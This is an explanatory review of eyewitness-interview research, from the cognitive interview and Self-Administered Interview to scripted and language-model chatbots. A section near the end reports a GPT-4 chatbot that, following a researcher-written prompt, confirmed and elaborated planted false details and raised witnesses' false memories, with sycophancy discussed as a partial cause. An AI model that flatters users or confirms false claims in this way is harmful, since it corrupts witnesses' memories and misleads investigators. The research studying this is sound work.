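The cognitive interview drew 21% more correct details from the children than a standard interview did, and the differences in errors and confabulations could have been due to chance. The instruction to change perspective evidently caused many of the confabulations, so without it the cognitive interview might have produced fewer than the standard one.

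Fisher and Geiselman also tested whether the aids make witnesses more suggestible, as critics feared hypnosis did. At the University of California, Los Angeles, 42 students saw two actors burst into a session and take away a projector. Two days later the students wrote down what they remembered, half of them after learning the four aids. They then answered questions, one containing a false detail and another a true one. For some students, the false detail was a "green backpack" that had been blue.

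When the researchers later asked about these details directly, 60% of students were right if the earlier question had contained the true detail, and 10% if it had contained the false one. This gap was 60 percentage points in the standard group and 40 in the cognitive group. The students who used the aids therefore relied less on the questioner, whether the questioner was right or wrong. An interviewer worried about steering would want this result, but the experiment was small. The aids changed the result by about ten points in each condition, which is only about two people if the groups were equal in size.

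The best-known field test involved robbery detectives in Miami. According to Simply Psychology's teaching page *Cognitive Interview Technique*, detectives trained in the enhanced version obtained 46% more statements, with over 90% accuracy. In real robberies, accuracy can only be judged against other evidence, so a detail that only one person noticed can't be checked. The test is therefore better evidence that trained detectives got longer accounts than that those accounts were true.

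Two meta-analyses pooled the research that followed. Köhnken and colleagues (1999) covered 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 interviewees. They found that the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of incorrect ones by 0.28. A typical witness in a cognitive interview therefore reported more correct details than about 81% of those in the control interviews, and more incorrect ones than about 61%. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) estimated a larger increase in correct details, 1.20 standard deviations, and a slightly smaller one in incorrect details, 0.24. They found no difference in confabulations, and older adults benefited more than younger ones.

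The handbook chapter *The cognitive interview* (2025) reviews more than 40 years of research and reaches a similarly positive conclusion for children, young adults and older adults. It adds that interviewers can adapt the method for traumatised witnesses and people from different cultures.

The size of the cognitive interview's benefit depends on what researchers compare it with. Smith and Shaw point out that the enhanced version without its special memory aids is an ordinary phased interview, with rapport, free recall and then questions. A comparison with detectives who constantly interrupt measures the value of that whole structure, while one with a good phased interview measures only what the aids add, which should be less.

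### Whether accuracy really stays the same

Köhnken and colleagues found that witnesses report more wrong details in cognitive interviews than in standard ones, but that the proportion of correct details is similar, averaging 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in standard ones. Supporters of the cognitive interview often say that it increases recall without reducing accuracy, which is close to the truth if accuracy means this proportion.

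Invented figures that match those percentages show how both can happen. Suppose a standard interview produces 41 correct details and 9 wrong ones, an accuracy of 82%, and a cognitive interview produces 57 correct details and 10 wrong ones, an accuracy of 85%. The police gain 16 correct details and one wrong one, which is a very good exchange. If accuracy had stayed at 82%, the 57 correct details would have come with 12 or 13 wrong ones.

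The early trials probably missed the increase in errors because they were too small. An experiment needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.28 standard deviations. Köhnken and colleagues pooled comparisons that averaged about 45 interviewees each. They also found that the enhanced version produced more errors than the original, and that the increase in errors was larger in adults than in children.

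In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) gave people two cognitive interviews about a filmed event, between two and seven days apart. The second interview produced new details and more errors, but accuracy within each interview held steady. When they combined the details from both interviews, counting each one once, accuracy was slightly lower than in the first interview alone. A police file is like this combined list, because a wrong detail stays in it even if the witness doesn't repeat it.

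The instruction to "report everything" could add errors by encouraging witnesses to mention details they doubt. Witnesses hold back some details because they seem trivial and others because they seem doubtful, and the instruction covers both. The customer may be certain about the robber's carrier bag but think it unimportant, and have only a vague idea that he wore a ring. If the instruction mainly brought out doubtful details, accuracy should fall noticeably. Accuracy stays steady in the meta-analyses, which suggests that most of the added details had been held back because they seemed trivial. Fisher and Geiselman also found that children who gave more detailed reports were hardly more likely to confabulate, with a correlation of 0.13.

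The interviews combined the instruction with other techniques, so none of this isolates its effect. The sensible precaution is to follow the instruction with "please don't guess" and ask the witness to say when they are unsure. The interviewer can then note the ring as a possibility.

### Witnesses who cannot picture the scene

Context reinstatement is designed for people who can form mental images. Between 2 and 4% of people have *aphantasia*, little or no ability to do this voluntarily. Dando, Nahouli and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, showed a one-minute film of a shop incident to 60 people with aphantasia and 60 with typical imagery, and interviewed them by video call 48 hours later.

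One third of each group received the mental instructions, with a five-second pause after each instruction. Before describing what had happened, another third drew whatever reminded them of it. The rest received neither aid. Everyone was told to report everything, avoid guessing and say if they couldn't remember. The table shows the average number of correct details out of 71.

| Before free recall | Typical imagery | Aphantasia |
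| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory aid | 35.1 | 31.9 |
| Mental context reinstatement | 37.6 | 22.9 |
| Drawing | 41.0 | 34.7 |

People with aphantasia did nearly as well as everyone else when they had no aid, and the difference could have been due to chance. The mental instructions reduced their recall by nine correct details, or 28%. They probably had their own ways of searching memory, and trying to follow instructions they couldn't carry out interfered with these. Errors and confabulations did not differ significantly between any conditions, but with 20 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

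The results for typical imagery also give reason not to expect too much from context reinstatement. It is the best-known part of the cognitive interview, but here it added only 2.5 correct details, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants without a memory aid were already getting a good interview, with rapport, uninterrupted recall and open questions about topics they had raised. For a short film seen two days earlier, that may have left little more for the mental instructions to help people remember.

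Drawing did better, significantly improving recall in people with typical imagery without harming it in those with aphantasia. In *Drawing to Remember*, an experiment with older adults, people gave about 31 correct details in free recall after sketching, 25 after mental context reinstatement and 22 with neither. Those who sketched also confabulated less than both other groups. Mental reinstatement did help, but its long series of instructions demands a lot of attention, while people who draw can choose their own cues and see them on paper.

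An interviewer usually won't know whether a witness has aphantasia, and many people with the condition may not know the word. The interviewer can ask, "Does it help you to picture things?" and offer paper to draw on if the answer is no. Drawing also avoids steering the witness, provided the interviewer hands over a blank sheet rather than a plan of the shop with the exits already marked.

### Why police seldom use the whole method

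The United Kingdom has tried harder than any other country to bring the cognitive interview into everyday policing. *The cognitive interview* (Milne, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) describes how police forces began in 1993 to train all operational officers, some 127,000 people, in the PEACE model, which includes the cognitive interview. The week-long course included two days on witnesses. Clarke and Milne's 2001 evaluation for the government found that officers interviewed suspects adequately but witnesses poorly. Later studies of real interviews found that officers used the memory aids sparingly, if at all, even after the training was lengthened.

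Officers usually explain this by saying that they lack time or that the techniques don't work. Officers told Dando, Wilcock and Milne (2008) that they used "report everything", the warning not to guess and context reinstatement more often than the changes of order and perspective, and found them more effective. Their preferences match the evidence reasonably well. But when researchers compared what officers said with what they did, they found that officers had often applied the techniques wrongly or given only part of the instructions.

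Milne and colleagues blame the organisation more than the method. Scandals over false confessions had made forces concentrate on suspects, many officers saw a witness interview as taking a statement, and nobody supervised those interviews. Some trainers knew little about memory. In one study, officers had taken an intensive course on interviewing suspects but only three days of training in the cognitive interview. They lacked empathy and dominated the conversation, even with willing witnesses. British forces now teach interviewing in five tiers. Recruits learn the essentials, and officers learn more techniques as they move on to more serious cases.

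Early trials showed that police could learn the method quickly and improve substantially, so the difficulty is getting them to keep using it. Most results in the meta-analyses come from interviewers who followed a protocol because an experiment required it. A police force that sends its officers on a short course should therefore expect a smaller gain.

Even with a shared script, an interview depends a lot on the people involved. Hudson and colleagues had 45 people each watch five short videos of confrontations. After four of the videos, a different interviewer each time questioned the witness, using the same sample script but in their own words and order. After the other video, the witness wrote an account on a computer. The particular pairing of interviewer and witness explained more of the variation in the quality of the accounts than either person did alone. But each pair met only once,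 so the variation attributed to the pairing must also include a good deal of chance.

### What fits into a few minutes

A full cognitive interview can take an hour or more, which is too long for an officer at the scene. Evidence suggests that shortened versions keep much of the benefit. In 2002, Rebecca Milne and Ray Bull tested the four original aids separately and in combination. According to Simply Psychology, the most effective combination was context reinstatement with "report everything". The other two aids are the easiest for officers to leave out, since changing the order is slow and changing perspective is risky.

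The "report everything" instruction needs some adjustment at the scene, where the officer wants a short account. Limiting it to a topic the witness has raised keeps the interview brief without encouraging the witness to leave out details. Context reinstatement is also less useful there, because a customer still in the shop can see the counter and hear the fridges. It may help more if the officer has taken them outside, or when a call handler speaks to someone who has gone home.

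| Part of the method | In a first interview | Possible wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handing over control | Yes. It takes one sentence. | "You saw it and I didn't, so take your time and I'll listen." |
| Report everything | Yes, about a topic the witness has raised | "Tell me everything you remember about the man, even small things. Please don't guess." |
| Context reinstatement | A brief version, if the witness has left the scene and is calm | "Before you start, think back to where you were and what was around you." |
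| Drawing | If nobody needs the information at once | "Draw anything that reminds you of what happened." |
| Questions fitted to the witness's image | Yes. Finish one person or place before moving on. | "Stay with the man at the counter. What else do you remember about him?" |
| Changing the order | Leave it for the formal interview | |
| Changing perspective | Leave it out | |

If police are about to show the witness a detained man, the officer should not use these techniques to get a detailed description of the culprit's face. In a 1999 experiment by Finger and Pezdek, people given a cognitive interview were worse at identifying a face than people given a standard one, but a delay of about half an hour removed the effect. A short description of build and clothing is enough for the search.

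A first interview can also be short because the witness will probably have more to give later. Participants in Odinot and colleagues' experiment recalled new details in their second interview, even though the first had been a full cognitive interview, held immediately after the film for some of them. A brief account may even improve the later one. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* reports that people who had given a quick initial account, in person or to a chatbot, were more accurate and confabulated less in a later interview than people who had not.

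## Questionnaires and scripted chatbots

After a large incident, police may have forty witnesses and only three officers to interview them. A form or an automated chat can take a first account from all forty at once, while their memories are fresh. The simplest of these tools follow a fixed script of questions written before the event.

Fixing the questions in advance rules out one kind of steering. A form printed last year can't contain anything from the radio message about the shop robber, so if a customer writes "baseball cap" on it, the form didn't suggest the cap. Specialists can check every question for leading words before any witness sees it, and all the witnesses then get the same wording. Witnesses also don't hear a murmured "Right" when an answer fits the police theory. Anyone who later reads the answers can also see the exact questions.

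But a badly worded question reaches every witness. If the form asks "What colour was the getaway car?", several customers may give a colour for a car that didn't exist, and a detective may take their agreement as corroboration. Researchers studying false memories have deliberately programmed a scripted chatbot with misleading questions.

A script also can't adapt to the witness's answers. If a customer writes that the robber dropped something near the freezer, the next question may be about the robber's shoes, whereas an officer would ask what he dropped. An officer might also notice that the customer looks puzzled, or realise that the customer has confused the robber with the shopkeeper who chased him, while a form would just record the confused answers.

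### The Self-Administered Interview

The best-studied form is the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that a witness fills in alone at the scene or soon afterwards. One of its three developers, Ronald Fisher, also helped to create the cognitive interview, and the booklet borrows several of that method's memory aids. Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, in *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence*, describe five sections in the original version:

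1. Background information, with an instruction to work through the booklet in order.
2. Instructions to picture the event again and then write a full account without guessing.
3. A request for a detailed description of the culprits, including hair, build and distinguishing features.
4. Space for a sketch showing where the witness and other people were.
5. Questions about things the witness may not have thought to mention, such as the lighting, the weather, anything blocking the view and other people who may have seen the event.

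A later version adds a section on vehicles. The free account comes before the narrower questions, as in a good interview, but some witnesses found the later sections repetitive, and one complained, "Everything written had to be covered again". Every witness gets the same form, so its repetition, unlike an officer's, gives no clue to what the police want. A witness may still feel obliged to think of something new.

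In the first trial, 55 people watched a film of suspicious characters apparently trying to break into cars. Some then filled in the booklet, some were simply asked to write everything down, and the rest had a cognitive interview without the changes of order and perspective. The booklet group reported an average of 70.7 correct details with 89% accuracy, the free-account group 41.5 with 91%, and the interview group 84.5 with 93%. The booklet clearly drew out more correct details than the free account. The difference in correct details between the booklet and the interview was not statistically significant, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The interview was significantly more accurate than the booklet.

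The second trial tested whether filling in the booklet helps people remember the event later. Half of the 42 participants completed it straight after watching the same film, which took about 30 minutes, and the other half were not asked to recall anything. A week later everyone wrote a free account. Those who had completed the booklet gave 62.0 correct details on average, against 45.9 for the others, and were 93% accurate, against 88%. Most of the gain was in descriptions of people. For objects, actions and the setting, the differences could have been due to chance.

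*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of 19 studies. Two of the reviewers helped develop the form and own part of its copyright, although police and researchers can use it for free.

| Effect of the form | Correct details | Wrong details | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the first account, compared with other ways of reporting | 23 more (0.99 standard deviations) | 3.3 more (0.75) | 2 points lower |
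| On a later account, compared with people who had not used the form | 11 more (0.56) | 0.9 fewer (may be chance) | 3 points higher |

About 87% of the extra details in the first account were correct, which is good for a booklet that needs no interviewer. But the increase in wrong details is three times the 0.24 standard deviations that Memon, Meissner and Fraser found for the cognitive interview. Horry and colleagues suspect that a warning against guessing works better when a person gives it, because a person can stress it, check that the witness has understood and repeat it.

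An experiment by Mac Giolla and Emberg, which the review includes, gives this idea some support. They compared the form with a live interview that followed the same structure. People reported 19.7 correct details and 5.2 wrong ones on the form, and 21.0 correct and 4.1 wrong in the interview. Across the three comparisons with another structured method, the form's advantage in correct details was small and could have been due to chance. Much of the form's benefit over free recall therefore seems to come from having a structure at all.

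In ten of the 19 comparisons of later accounts, the control group had recalled nothing at first, and in the other nine it had given an early free account. The form's advantage looked smaller in those nine, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.06). Part of the benefit may come from any serious early attempt to recall the event.

Horry and colleagues included only experiments in which people used the form within an hour of the event, and other research suggests it helps less when completed a day or more later. Police forces in Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany have adopted it, and the College of Policing recommends it for incidents with many witnesses who can complete it before leaving the scene. According to *From Laboratory to the Street* (Hope, Gabbert and Fisher, 2011), it also helps officers set priorities. Its developers advise against relying on it for traumatised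 witnesses or victims of violent or sexual crime, who should have someone with them when they give their account.

### Speaking, typing and later misinformation

Half an hour of writing is a lot to ask of someone who has just seen a crime. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could speak their answers instead. They showed 93 Portuguese university students a three-minute film of two men hiding a body. Thirty minutes later, a third typed their answers to a digital version of the form, a third read the same form and answered aloud, and a third gave no account.

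Giving the account aloud took 18 minutes and typing it took 30. The spoken accounts contained 80.9 correct details and the typed ones 73.3, a difference that could have been due to chance, and accuracy was about 90% in both. A week later, the students recalled 70.2 correct details if they had spoken, 67.1 if they had typed and 51.0 if they had given no early account. Speaking therefore saved time without any apparent loss of detail or accuracy, and it would also help people who find writing difficult.

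Older witnesses may cope with typing better than police expect. In *Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information* (Adam, 2025), 82 people watched a film and then typed answers to a human interviewer's questions. Those aged 55 and over correctly reported 63% of the scoreable details, compared with 47% for those aged 18 to 29. But everyone had signed up online, so the experiment can't have included many people who struggle with computers.

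Gomes and colleagues also tested whether the form protects witnesses against misinformation. Four days after the film, the students read a mock news report with eight false details, for example that the dead man was a woman. Three days later, those who had given no early account repeated an average of 0.90 false details, while the groups that had used the form averaged 0.55 and 0.58. The difference could have been due to chance, but the students repeated so few false details that a protective effect would have been hard to detect.

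Earlier results conflict. Gabbert and others found in 2012 that people who had completed the form better resisted false details from a news report and from misleading questions. Two other teams, one using a modified form, found no protection when the false details came from a discussion. Gomes and colleagues suggest that timing explains some of the disagreement, because in the experiments that found protection, people encountered the misinformation shortly before the final test.

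A newer experiment makes that explanation less convincing. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, gave 141 people either the form, a written free recall task or no early task. A week or two later, they read a misleading narrative and then answered multiple-choice questions. Neither kind of early account made them less susceptible to the misinformation. Police should therefore use the form to collect details early and reduce forgetting, but still warn witnesses about what they may hear afterwards.

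An early account can also preserve mistakes. In the experiment by Gomes and colleagues, students repeated 67% of their correct details a week later, but also 55% of their wrong ones. An interviewer who hears the same wrong detail twice may trust it because the witness was consistent.

### ChatCharlie

A chatbot can present a script one question at a time. Coral Dando and Charlotte Adam based ChatCharlie on the College of Policing's guidance for initial accounts and built it with an online survey service, without a language model. Its questions were all written in advance, and the witness's answers determine only which ones appear.

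ChatCharlie tells the witness not to guess and to say when they don't know something. It asks for a full account in the witness's own words, then asks twice for anything to add. It next asks about the view and the number of people the witness saw. For each person, it asks about the face, general appearance, clothing on the top half, bottom half and feet, and anything the person had with them. Finally, the witness can add to the account or change it.

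After the free account, ChatCharlie replies, "Thank you, that is really helpful." Every witness gets the same reply, so it can't favour particular answers the way an officer's praise can. But a witness who doesn't know this may still feel they have got something right.

The script also steers witnesses toward certain topics, with detailed questions about people and none about vehicles. A customer who forgot to mention the car outside would get only general invitations to add more. It also has every witness describe each person's face, which could make those people harder to recognize later.

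In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, 90 adults aged 18 to 54 watched a one-minute film in which two people rob a small shop and run away while the shopkeeper chases them. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of three groups. Within ten minutes, one group gave a first account to ChatCharlie and a second group gave theirs to a human interviewer with a fixed list of questions. The third group gave no account. A week later, the same interviewer questioned everyone from a script that included free recall and follow-up questions. Adam describes these later interviews as video calls and gives a 15-minute limit for the first account, but neither difference would affect the main result.

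| Later interview, average per person | ChatCharlie first | Human interviewer first | No early account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct details | 56.7 | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Errors | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Confabulations | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 89.9% | 85.2% |
| Completeness (of 111 details) | 51% | 47% | 34% |

Both groups that had given an early account reported significantly more correct details and were significantly more accurate than the group that hadn't. The short exchange with ChatCharlie needs no officer and brought a large benefit. The ChatCharlie group gave 18.5 more correct details than the group with no early account and only 0.7 more wrong ones (errors and confabulations combined).

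Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. The text reports that people with no early account confabulated most, but the table shows that they confabulated least. The table's figures match the sum of the separate figures for free recall and questioning in Adam's thesis. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think an early account reduces confabulation. Some accuracy figures for the separate phases also don't fit the statistical tests beside them. For free recall, for example, the text reports a significant difference between 92.7% and 92.1%, which is far too small to be significant in groups of 30 people. The overall figures in the table are safer to use.

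The comparison group did nothing after the film, so the main result can't separate the effect of ChatCharlie's questions from the effect of practice in recalling the event. A blank page headed "Write down everything you remember" might have produced much of the same gain. A fourth group given only that page would have shown how much the script adds.

The comparison with a human interviewer is also uncertain. The ChatCharlie group did slightly better in the later interview, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because scores varied widely, the data are compatible with anything from about 4 fewer correct details in the ChatCharlie group to about 12 more. In the first accounts, the human interviewers obtained 39.5 correct details and the chatbot 37.0, with a plausible range from 3.5 more for the chatbot to 8.4 more for the interviewers. A police force that would accept losing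 two or three details but not eight can't yet tell which to expect, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may be too small to settle the question.

The experiment included no misleading questions, so it didn't test whether a chatbot can lead a witness or protect one from being led. The human interviewers also worked from a fixed list, so the chatbot was compared only with people who couldn't improvise. A skilled officer might have done better by following up on what the witness said, while a careless one might have suggested a detail the witness hadn't mentioned, such as a cap.

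People who spoke to an interviewer were more confident in their first account than those who used ChatCharlie, averaging 3.5 versus 2.8 on a five-point scale. Confidence did not predict accuracy, so investigators shouldn't assume a hesitant typed account is inaccurate.

### Spot, and questions that follow the answer

A chatbot can follow a mostly fixed script but use the witness's own words in its follow-up questions. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, tested a research version of Spot, a chatbot for reporting harassment and discrimination at work. It combined a fixed sequence of questions with software that picked out keywords from the answers. If someone mentioned Mike, for example, the chatbot could reply with a cued invitation that added nothing the witness hadn't said: "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

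The researchers analysed answers from 127 people, who had watched a video of less than two minutes in which a man pressures a female colleague to go on a date and hints at a promotion. Participants then reported the incident as if it had happened to them. One group answered a single open request, another saw a list of fixed questions, a third got the same questions one at a time in a chat, and the fourth used the chatbot with tailored follow-ups. All four tools looked like a text conversation on a phone.

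| Average per person | Correct details | Descriptive details | Wrong details | Accuracy, from these averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One open request | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Fixed questions in a list | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 87% |
| Fixed questions as a chat | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 89% |
| Chat with tailored follow-ups | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 92% |

Presenting the fixed questions as a chat made little difference, so the conversational format seems to add nothing by itself. People who got the tailored follow-ups reported about twice as many descriptive details as people in the fixed chat, a significant difference. Descriptive details were relevant details that no question had specifically requested, or background facts that appeared as text in the video.

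The tailored chatbot drew significantly more correct details overall than the single open request, but not significantly more than the other tools. Minhas and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis to compare how well the data fit a predicted advantage for the tailored chatbot over the fixed one with how well they fit no difference. The result favoured an advantage by about 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. These totals therefore don't fully support their conclusion that the tailored chatbot drew more accurate information than the other tools.

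The researchers had a stake in the result. The company All Turtles funded the work on behalf of Spot, and one of the three researchers had co-created the product. They declared this and registered their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. But they excluded 33 of the 161 participants, either for misunderstanding the task or for answering the first question with a single sentence. Real witnesses will do both, and an automated interviewer has to work for them too. The experiment included no human interviewer and no later interview, so it can't show how Spot compares with an officer or whether using it preserves memory.

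### How far a script should adapt

The comparison between the two Spot chats is the most direct evidence here of what an interview loses with a fixed script. Witnesses gave more description when the chat followed their words, with no sign of more mistakes. But then no one can check every question in advance, because the program completes the questions during the interview.

Even a simple keyword rule can produce a leading question. Suppose a customer writes, "I thought he had a gun, but it was his phone." A program that picks out the keyword "gun" might reply, "You referred to a gun. Please tell me more about the gun." This reply implies that there was a gun, but a check for new vocabulary would pass it because the customer used the word first. Minhas and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot could misidentify keywords and ask an awkward question. That may only annoy a user who is talking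 about a colleague, but police might act on an answer about a gun.

A program that always asks about the weapon first would also steer the witness by its choice of topic, even if it copied every word correctly. Letting the witness choose the topic avoids both problems. After the free account, the chatbot could ask, "Which person, place or thing do you remember more about?" and then invite the witness to describe whatever they name. Every question would still have fixed wording.

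The choice also depends on what the police need. When forty witnesses mostly saw the same thing, identical questions make their accounts easy to compare and show which people an officer should call first. The only witness who saw the robber's face needs a person who can follow up on a half-finished thought. An officer should read that witness's form soon after it arrives and call them with an open question about anything unclear, such as "You wrote that he dropped something. Tell me more about that."

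## Language models as interviewers

A language model, unlike a script, can write a new question in response to what the witness has just said. Developers control the model mainly through a *prompt*, a set of written instructions that it receives along with the conversation so far. Specialists can check the prompt in advance but not the questions, because the model writes those during the interview.

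A target can enter such an interview in several ways. A police force might add the case file to the prompt, including the radio message about a man in a baseball cap or the other customers' accounts. Even without the file, a model has learned from its training text what usually happens in robberies, so it might ask about a mask or a getaway car. Officers have similar expectations, but a badly written prompt, like a badly worded form, affects every witness interviewed with it.

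### A chatbot told to confirm false details

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery in a supermarket. After playing Pac-Man for a few minutes, 50 answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey. Another 50 got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and 50 got them from a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. The remaining 50, the control group, answered no questions at this stage.

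Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Another included the phrase "the robber with the tattoo", though no robber had one. Everyone then answered follow-up questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of the midpoint as a false memory.

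| Group | False details accepted at first | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five false details, though the paper sometimes describes them as shares of users. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot at first accepted 1.82 false details on average, significantly more than any other group. The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot could have been due to chance.

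The researchers, not GPT-4, wrote the misleading questions, including the one about a car. They also instructed the chatbot to call an answer consistent with the evidence if it matched either the truth or the planted falsehood. Otherwise, the chatbot was to say that the answer conflicted with the evidence or with what most people had said. The prompt usually asked for extra detail as well.

When one participant answered yes to the question about the security camera, the chatbot said this was correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, and added that the camera had probably filmed it. The participant thus read about the car three times in one exchange. Another participant wasn't sure whether any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it.

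Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, but the chatbot was following a prompt and contradicted the user in the exchange about the tattoo. The experiment shows that confirming and elaborating feedback can mislead a witness. It didn't include a model with neutral instructions, so it can't show how often a language model would mislead witnesses without being told to. It also didn't include a human interviewer giving the same feedback, though earlier experiments had found such feedback harmful when it came from a person.

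The scripted chatbot asked the same questions as GPT-4 but did not comment on the answers, so comparing the two separates the effect of the questions from that of the feedback. The scripted chatbot's users accepted 16 percentage points more of the false details than the control group did, and GPT-4's feedback added another 9.6 points. Nearly two thirds of the total increase therefore came with the leading questions, which could also have been asked by an officer or printed on a form.

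The results also limit how strongly a "yes" after such an interview can support a detail. Even if every witness confirmed a true detail, 36.4% would confirm a false one, so the likelihood ratio could be at most 100 ÷ 36.4, or about 2.7. The maximum for the control group is 9.3. If a detail had a 20% chance of being true beforehand, a "yes" to the follow-up question after the GPT-4 interview could raise that chance to at most 41%.

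After a week, the GPT-4 group differed significantly only from the control group. Its lead over the scripted chatbot had shrunk slightly, from 9.6 to 8.4 points, so the effect of the feedback may well have lasted, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The control group's false memories nearly doubled over the same week. The first round of follow-up questions may partly explain the increase, because "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" suggested a car to people who hadn't heard one mentioned.

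Chan and colleagues report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3. Some of this difference comes from the number of false memories in each group rather than confidence in them. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros where there was no false memory.

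Police could not easily pick out the people most at risk of forming false memories. Age, gender and education made no significant difference, although the researchers had predicted that they would. People with less chatbot experience had more false memories, as did those who were more familiar with AI in general or more interested in criminal investigations.

### An honest chatbot for comparison

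*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, included an honest chatbot as well as a misleading one. The 180 participants read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with one of the chatbots, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot mixed false points with true ones.

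People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a report for the psychology news site PsyPost. The misleading summary also seemed to increase false memories a little, but Hedrih reports that this difference could have been due to chance. The honest chatbot had no such effect, so talking to a chatbot does not seem to have been harmful in itself. False information apparently distorted memory more in a conversation than in a summary.

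This experiment differed substantially from a witness interview, and each group had only 36 people. Participants read about elections, drug development or shoplifting instead of seeing an event, and they took the memory test soon afterwards. The honest chatbot could also draw on the article, whereas a chatbot interviewing the customer from the shop has no reliable account of the robbery. If it says anything about the robbery beyond what the customer has said, it may give the customer false information, even if it has been instructed to be honest.

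### ChatGPT's questions to children

In the experiments with misleading chatbots, researchers chose the false information in advance. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, let the model write its own questions. They showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a short video of a man and a child playing and taking photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for 40 of the children, and university students with no training in interviewing questioned the other 38. The first group spoke to an assistant, who typed each child's answers into ChatGPT and read its next question aloud. Of the 36 children in this group whose opinions the researchers analysed, 22 thought a person had come up with the questions.

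The model and the students received nearly identical guidelines, which told them to "try to always use open questions". Neither did.

| Type of question | ChatGPT-3.5 | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open, such as "Tell me about his hat" | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive, such as "What did they photograph?" | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Closed, such as "Did he wear a hat?" | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Too long, or several questions at once | 6.2% | 2.5% |
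| Repeated | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Unrelated to the video | 0.5% | 9.3% |

Only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was open, yet the paper concludes that it was "competent in formulating questions that adhere to best practice guidelines". By the researchers' coding, 71% of its questions were of types they don't recommend. It stayed on the subject better than the students and repeated itself less, but the students set a low standard. The coding also had no separate category for leading questions, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT or the students introduced a detail the child hadn't mentioned.

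ChatGPT's interviews were much shorter, averaging about 11 questions compared with the students' 23. The children reported an average of 8.5 different correct details to ChatGPT and 7.5 to the students, both only about a tenth of what the videos contained. The difference could have been due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from about one fewer detail for ChatGPT to three more. Children also gave ChatGPT fewer false details per interview, about two compared with about three for the students, but not significantly fewer per question.

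Sun and colleagues emphasise that ChatGPT got about twice as many new correct details per question as the students did. ChatGPT tended to stop once the child had provided some information, while the students kept going. This probably explains some of the advantage, because a child who has just watched a one-minute video gives most of what they remember in the first few answers. ChatGPT's questions also came after a longer pause, 8.6 seconds compared with 3.5, because the assistant had to type. The researchers suggest that the extra time helped the children think, and an officer could give them that time by waiting.

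Interviewers read in the guidelines that abused children are often reluctant to talk and that the game "might have involved conversation and photographs taken". An interviewer could then ask "Did the man take photographs?" before the child had mentioned any. Since there were photographs in the videos, a child who simply agreed would have been credited with a correct detail. The experiment therefore can't separate memory from agreement on this point, as it could have if some interviewers had been told about something that hadn't happened.

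### What a better prompt can fix

Instructions with more examples can greatly improve a model's questions. Järvilehto and colleagues asked GPT-4, Llama 2 (an older open model), 60 psychologists and 60 other adults to write the next question for excerpts from real interviews in cases of suspected child abuse. The researchers first gave the models the same guidance as the people, then a new prompt with less explanation of the question types and more direct examples of good and bad questions.

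| Who wrote the question | Invitations | Option-posing questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, original guidance | 10.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4, new prompt | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, original guidance | 0.5% | 74.1% |
| Llama 2, new prompt | 18.0% | 4.9% |
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 31.4% |
| Other adults | 4.7% | 36.9% |

Changing the prompt made far more difference than being a psychologist did. The comparison with people is a little unfair, though, because the psychologists had no special training in investigative interviews and nobody could reread the guidance while writing. The coding also left out leading questions, so the table doesn't show how many of the invitations introduced a detail the child hadn't mentioned.

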